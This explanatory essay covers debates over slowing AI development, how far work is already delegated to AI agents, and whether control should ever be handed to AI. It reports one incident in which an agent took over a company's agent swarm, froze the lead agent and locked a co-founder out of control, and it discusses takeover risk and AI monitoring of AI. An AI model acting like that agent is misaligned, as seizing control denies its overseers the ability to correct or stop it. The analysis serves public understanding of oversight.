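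Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI in a race. If both this estimate and his 15% for Plan A refer to extinction, the plan reduces the risk by at least 35 percentage points. Someone who put the risk in a race at 5% would reach the opposite conclusion about whether the delay is worthwhile, because no plan could reduce that risk by more than 5 points. Medical progress under Plan A would make the delay less harmful, but this large disagreement about the danger would remain.

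### Too short, or unnecessary

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a complete halt to work on more capable general AI. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says the halt "could mean decades". Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to settle on wrong answers, according to thezvi. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

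AI 2040 argues that a long shutdown would probably collapse, perhaps when a new president took office, and leave people no better prepared. It still treats Plan S as a serious option, and Kokotajlo grants that the plan would spare people the social upheaval of the 2030s.

Critics on the other side think there is nothing to delay. Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI research has steeply diminishing returns, so runaway improvement is improbable, and that monitoring every large computer would be "a recipe for authoritarianism". METR's November findings on Anthropic are some evidence against his claim about diminishing returns, though a doubling in pace at one company is far from runaway improvement. His objection to monitoring holds even if the danger is real, but Mowshowitz replies that governments already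 impose worse restrictions for weaker reasons.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, asks what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe by pausing in 2023. This is a good argument against stopping too early. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, answered that he and his co-authors want to develop AI quickly until it matches top experts and pause only then, when researchers would have the relevant systems to study.

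Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, says he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to AI 2040's position if he expected superintelligence in 2030. Since he doesn't know, he suggests that both sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have passed earlier warning lines with little thought.

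### Whether governments would agree

Several critics think that China would never accept a deal that left it permanently behind, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If so, there may be no terms both would sign. Another reader thinks a government that believed AI was this dangerous would take over the AI companies, an outcome AI 2040 leaves out. Mowshowitz answers that many agreements look impossible until a crisis, and that this can change quickly, as it did when governments handed out trillions of dollars during the COVID-19 pandemic.

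Parts of the plan may also be useful on their own. Greenblatt, one of the scenario's six named authors, thinks that verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even without the rest. Kokotajlo would be very happy with independent auditors if companies refused to publish their research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow progress in both countries, because China's relies heavily on America's.

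Timing has become a more serious problem since July. In the scenario, AI has not even automated coding by the end of 2028, which leaves time for an election and a treaty. Kokotajlo already thought events would probably move a bit faster than this. In November he and his colleagues decided that AI able to replace human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. If they are right, a president taking office in January 2029 could be too late to make the deal.

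### Whether a handover should be the aim

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the plan, would like a slower handover than the one in the scenario. According to Mowshowitz, so would the authors. A story has to set the handover in some year, but readers may remember 2040 and forget the conditions, so Ngo suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz thinks critics would then have complained about the lack of dates.

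John Wittle, another commenter Mowshowitz quotes, objects that people in the scenario guard AI as an enemy until they give it power, then expect it to cooperate. Mowshowitz agrees that researchers should pay more attention to cooperation, but thinks people could change their approach without abandoning the plan. Even if the guards and tests worked, people would have much less evidence about how AI would behave once they could no longer stop it than about how it behaved under their control.

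## How much is delegated to AI now, and whether control should be handed over

AI 2040 proposes that people hand a few powers to AI after a decade of gathering evidence that it deserves them. Nobody has handed over a major power so far, but people already delegate a great deal of work to AI, most of all in software. Any timeline for a handover should start from how closely people still supervise that work.

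### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development. At level 4 of the index, Claude leads the work while people supervise. The share of the company's research at this level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous.

Leading research is harder than writing code. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's stock market filing. At about that time, Claude was leading a quarter of the research. People could still set the goal and stop the work in that quarter, but a researcher who supervises a hundred projects knows much less about each than one who runs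 two.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model may overrate a similar model's work. But a constant error can't explain the rise. If the raters had wrongly placed one in ten pieces of work at level 4, the February figure would have been around 10% instead of under 1%. The error could still have grown if much more of the work was close to the boundary by August, where ratings are easiest to get wrong. An outside team could check this by rating a sample of the same records.

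Other companies' progress is harder to follow without a comparable index. Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* (thezvi) that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to get reports on how much of the AI research process companies have automated.

### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* covers customers who use its agents. In Claude Code, half of the agent's turns (the stretches it works before stopping) lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. These are the agent's own working times, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's time horizons.

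People gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were still delegating, but had switched from approving every step in advance to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

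Intervening after an agent has acted helps only if someone can undo the action. Anthropic estimated that about 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, agents that take a million actions a month would take about 8,000 irreversible ones. The study predates the current models, and here too Claude classified the actions.

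Shopping is a newer example. Purchases through AI agents grew 80-fold in the three months to late November 2026, from a tiny base, according to thezvi. That rate, a doubling about every two weeks, can't last long. The figure doesn't show how many buyers approved the purchase before the agent paid. This would be useful to measure, because AI 2027 predicted that most people would insist on approving purchases at first.

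A right to overrule an agent is also of little use without the means to do it. In the same month Sy Campos, who works at a company that uses a swarm of agents internally, described how one agent, running on OpenAI's Astra 6.2, took over the swarm. It froze the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling the others, though nobody there had agreed to give up control. The trouble began when the co-founder asked about an old software vulnerability and content filters stopped the lead agent. This is one company's account of one accident, so it is weak evidence of how common such lockouts are.

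### Albania's virtual minister

The best-known case in government is Albania's. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the country's online public services, as minister for public procurement. He said decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step, and that this would rid the tenders of corruption.

Diella had much less legal power than the title of minister suggests. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person remained answerable for what it did. Opposition politicians still called the appointment unconstitutional.

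In December 2025 a court placed the director of the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The allegations concern the officials, not the software, but they show why Diella's title mattered less than who ran the system. Even if an AI scores every bid fairly, an official can write the requirements so that only one company qualifies.

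### Laws that keep a person responsible

European law already limits how far an organisation can remove people from decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The law makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise, but the person can usually ask for a human to review the case. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision covered by Article 22 if the lender relies on it heavily.

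Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

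California passed a law in 2026 that bans employers from firing workers based solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025.

A reviewer can comply with laws like these and add very little. Someone who must confirm 200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably agree with most of them. The AI Act also exempts military systems, so it doesn't apply where Gawdat's generals face the strongest pressure to drop the human veto. But the laws would make a civilian handover easier to notice, because a European parliament that wanted AI to make the final decision on loans or jobs would first have to repeal or rewrite them.

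### Losing influence without deciding to

Legal rights may not be enough to preserve human control if institutions stop depending on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without an abrupt takeover. Its premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, officials and soldiers. AI could weaken this implicit form of control, as well as explicit ones such as voting and consumer choice.

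In the economy, workers can quit and customers can spend their money elsewhere. If AI does most of the work, people earn a smaller share of income and have less to spend. Suppose households now provide 70 of every 100 dollars that companies receive, and firms run by AI provide 30. If those shares were reversed, an electricity supplier would lose more by disappointing data centres than by disappointing families, so families' needs would come second even if nobody disliked them.

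Culture has so far spread through human minds. Ideas that ruin the people who believe them tend to spread less well, which gives people some protection. If AI systems write much of what people read, recommend it to them and keep them company, ideas can spread because machines pass them on. People would still choose what to watch and believe, but their options would depend less and less on what is good for them.

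The state also needs people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the army, and a government that loses their cooperation struggles to govern. A state that taxes AI companies and relies on AI for administration and policing needs much less of that cooperation. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in oil states, where rulers who live on oil money are often less accountable to their citizens. Elections might continue, but voters would have little leverage over a government that ignored the result.

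Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and media that favour AI, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason not to slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and end in catastrophe, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

One objection is that people can stop working without losing power. Pensioners earn no wages, but they vote, own property and have a great deal of influence in most democracies. If everyone owned a share of the machines, a fall in wages might matter much less. This is a good objection to the claim that unemployment alone makes people powerless. The comparison with pensioners is less reassuring if everyone stops working, because today's pensioners live in countries that still need taxpayers and soldiers, and few people own much of an AI company.

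Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil. It grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. This suggests the outcome isn't fixed, but a country whose institutions are weak when AI takes over most of its work may do worse.

Another reply is that honest AI advisers like those AI 2040 proposes could warn people in time, but a warning doesn't help much if each company or country would lose by acting alone. Governments have sometimes solved such problems, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But companies had affordable substitutes for those chemicals, and it is not obvious what could replace cheap AI labour.

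The theory is also hard to test early. Rising AI use and falling wages would fit it, but they would fit many other theories too. A change in whom governments respond to would be stronger evidence. Researchers already compare public opinion with the laws that parliaments pass, and they could check whether the two diverge first in the countries where AI replaces the most labour.

### The "silent consensus"

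Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, has a similar worry about competition. His OpenAI essay *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture, gives only his own views. It describes a company where AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and decides where to invest. If human managers only slow it down, the owners have a strong incentive to take their "hands off the wheel". If this happened everywhere, people would lose control of the economy without anyone planning it.

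Ball thinks much of the AI industry quietly accepts this outcome because people believe it is inevitable, not because they believe it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Someone can expect a handover and still oppose it. The writer Ruxandra Teslo likewise said that some people in the field want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

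By then critics were calling the idea of planning to let AI take charge "handoverism". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI". Sam Altman had said earlier that month that a cure for cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old company slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human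 control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills cited Amodei's statements to support the story. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give people orders, and he described a possible economy in which AI allocates resources. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Most of these remarks could describe either delegation or a handover.

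The report is weak evidence of a plan. Its sources are anonymous, and Mowshowitz thinks that "top AI executives" was largely code for a talking point that often comes from OpenAI, a direct competitor. He also points out that any session with a coding agent gives AI some decision-making power. The closest he could find to an endorsement was a 2023 slide, which he doubts the company had fully approved. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has also rejected the claim of a silent consensus. The report may still be right about what some employees believe, since employees can hold views that their chief executive doesn't share.

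### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions than democracy can make for thousands of years. He doubts this claim but would reject autocracy even if the claim were true, and he thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to rule by AI.

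Amodei's objection also answers Gawdat's case for rule by AI, because it doesn't depend on how well the AI would rule. But it doesn't settle the harder case in which a large majority votes, freely and after long debate, to give an AI permanent control of nuclear weapons, as in AI 2040. Though that decision would be democratic when made, later voters could never reverse it, so someone who values self-determination has to say whether it includes the right to give it up.

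Amodei separated governance from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said his view of the latter was mixed. It would save many lives, but he gave several reasons for caution:

- AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people can control it.
- Companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt.
- Researchers may not be able to trust the alignment work that AI does for them.
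- People may prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI does them better.

He was fairly specific about the first of these. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision. An AFP report in The Straits Times noted that he didn't say where the line should be.

Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to keep governance and automation apart. Software that decides who receives a disability benefit does clerical work, but applicants experience its decisions as the government's. If AI made thousands of such decisions and officials rarely looked at them, voters could lose much of their influence over policy without anyone formally breaking Amodei's rule.

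He also accused rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products. He is largely right about the products, since OpenAI and Google sell agents for the same kinds of work. Anthropic has its own commercial reasons to reject the accusation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that the company's shares had started trading a week before and that day dipped below their first-day price.

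Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk, who expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", reposted the statement with the word "Interesting". So by the end of November, the heads of the companies at the centre of the quarrel had all said publicly that people should stay in control, but they had said much less about how people would do so.

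### Proposals for keeping control

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, makes the most specific proposal. It would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold and, at the first threshold, that people could still monitor the AI.

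OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Suppose a model gives the first correct word of a two-word passage a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

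A model can't easily improve its perplexity score by guessing what the examiner wants. But companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and split it into words the same way. Perplexity is also a poor measure of skills that a model learns in later training, such as acting as an agent. And a cap on intelligence doesn't limit delegation, because a government could hand control of its budget to a system well below any threshold.

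OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future, and asks every leading company to say the same. This is a strong commitment on paper, but to test it, someone would have to say in advance what evidence would show that control couldn't be kept. OpenAI also leaves the crucial limit on how far AI may exceed people for society to decide.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, suggests using trusted AI to monitor other AI systems. Well-aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. He admits that companies will lose control if they stay on their current course, so his approach needs a cap on the speed of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

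Amodei proposes legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the five principles in his November essay include compulsory risk assessments even for models that a company uses only internally, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and regulators who can block a dangerous model. A legal waiting period would also keep a new model from developing its successor on its own. These measures would give people more chances to say no. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful work can make the risks very small.

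Ball's remedies are more drastic, at least according to a hostile article in the Harvard Salient, a student magazine. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that he would restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The magazine thinks this would create a state-backed monopoly. The worry is fair, because if a few officials and executives controlled all advanced AI, everyone else might have no more say than they would under an AI ruler.

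### What each position needs to be true

| Position | Who holds something close to it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over some powers once AI has earned trust | AI 2040 | People can find out whether an AI is trustworthy before it has power over them, and it stays trustworthy afterwards |
| Delegate widely but always keep a veto | Amodei, Barak | People understand enough to use the veto well, and rivals who drop theirs don't win |
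| Don't build superintelligence | Mowshowitz, MIRI | Governments can stop every company and country, for as long as necessary |

People who favour a handover often point to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Safety can be measured this way for cars because they make millions of trips and crashes are easy to count. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes 3,000 decisions without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million decisions without a serious mistake. A fleet of taxis can make that many decisions, but countries decide whether to launch a nuclear missile far too rarely for an AI to be tested this way.

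The shortage of test cases would matter much less if people could prove that a system would behave well, which is the hope in AI 2040. Without such a proof, they would have to judge an AI by its past behaviour. Current AI systems mostly seem nice, and in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much this tells us about the way much more powerful systems would treat people.

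A veto can also add errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and a human reviewer catches half of its mistakes but also overrules 2% of its correct decisions. Without the reviewer, 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong. With the reviewer, about 25 are wrong, because 5 of the AI's mistakes remain and the reviewer adds about 20. The veto is still worth keeping if letting a mistake through would do more than four times as much harm as blocking a correct decision, which is plausible for a missile launch but much less so for a parking fine.

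As AI improves, the gap in accuracy will grow, and so will the temptation to drop the veto where mistakes do little harm. The position therefore requires a way to protect the vetoes that matter from competition. The OpenAI employee roon is doubtful. He finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle, but says that organisations keep giving AI more of themselves because those that do so succeed.

Mowshowitz concludes that the alternatives to a handover are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* takes a similar view of full AGI, which it compares to adding a new and more capable species to the Earth. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote it, would still allow powerful AI tools, as long as no system combined high intelligence with great generality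 and autonomy.

With such a ban, nobody would have to choose between a veto and a handover. But it wouldn't stop the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because tools that are merely good could still replace most workers. It also depends on enforcement, and the longer a ban lasts, the more chances somebody has to break it.

Kokotajlo doubts that people will get to choose whether to hand over control. He told Patel that unless companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AI will be "running the show in a couple years".

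### Whether present delegation supports a ten-year date

Anthropic's index rose by about 25 points in six months. If it keeps rising at that pace, Claude will lead all of the company's research by early 2028. New methods often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Such a curve through the same two data points reaches 90% by about February 2027. Two data points aren't enough to tell which shape is right, but both projections are far shorter than ten years.

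Both calculations are about work that Claude leads while people supervise. The share that would matter for a handover is work with no human supervision, which Anthropic put at zero. A forecaster can't calculate a growth rate from zeros, so the index can't be used to predict when people will stop supervising, let alone when they will lose the ability to resume supervising.

Past automation gives little support for a fixed delay either. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, yet they still fly with two pilots. Driverless taxis, by contrast, began carrying the public in Phoenix in 2020, only about a decade after Google started its self-driving project. States can still stop driverless cars. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's driverless cars left the streets at once.

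Gawdat's timeline of 12 to 15 years and AI 2040's timeline of a decade would both need evidence of how often authorities withdraw an AI system that people have come to depend on, how long withdrawal takes, and whether either is changing. Supervision levels and session lengths measure how much people delegate. The Cruise suspension is a single case, but it tests whether people can take back the work they have delegated.
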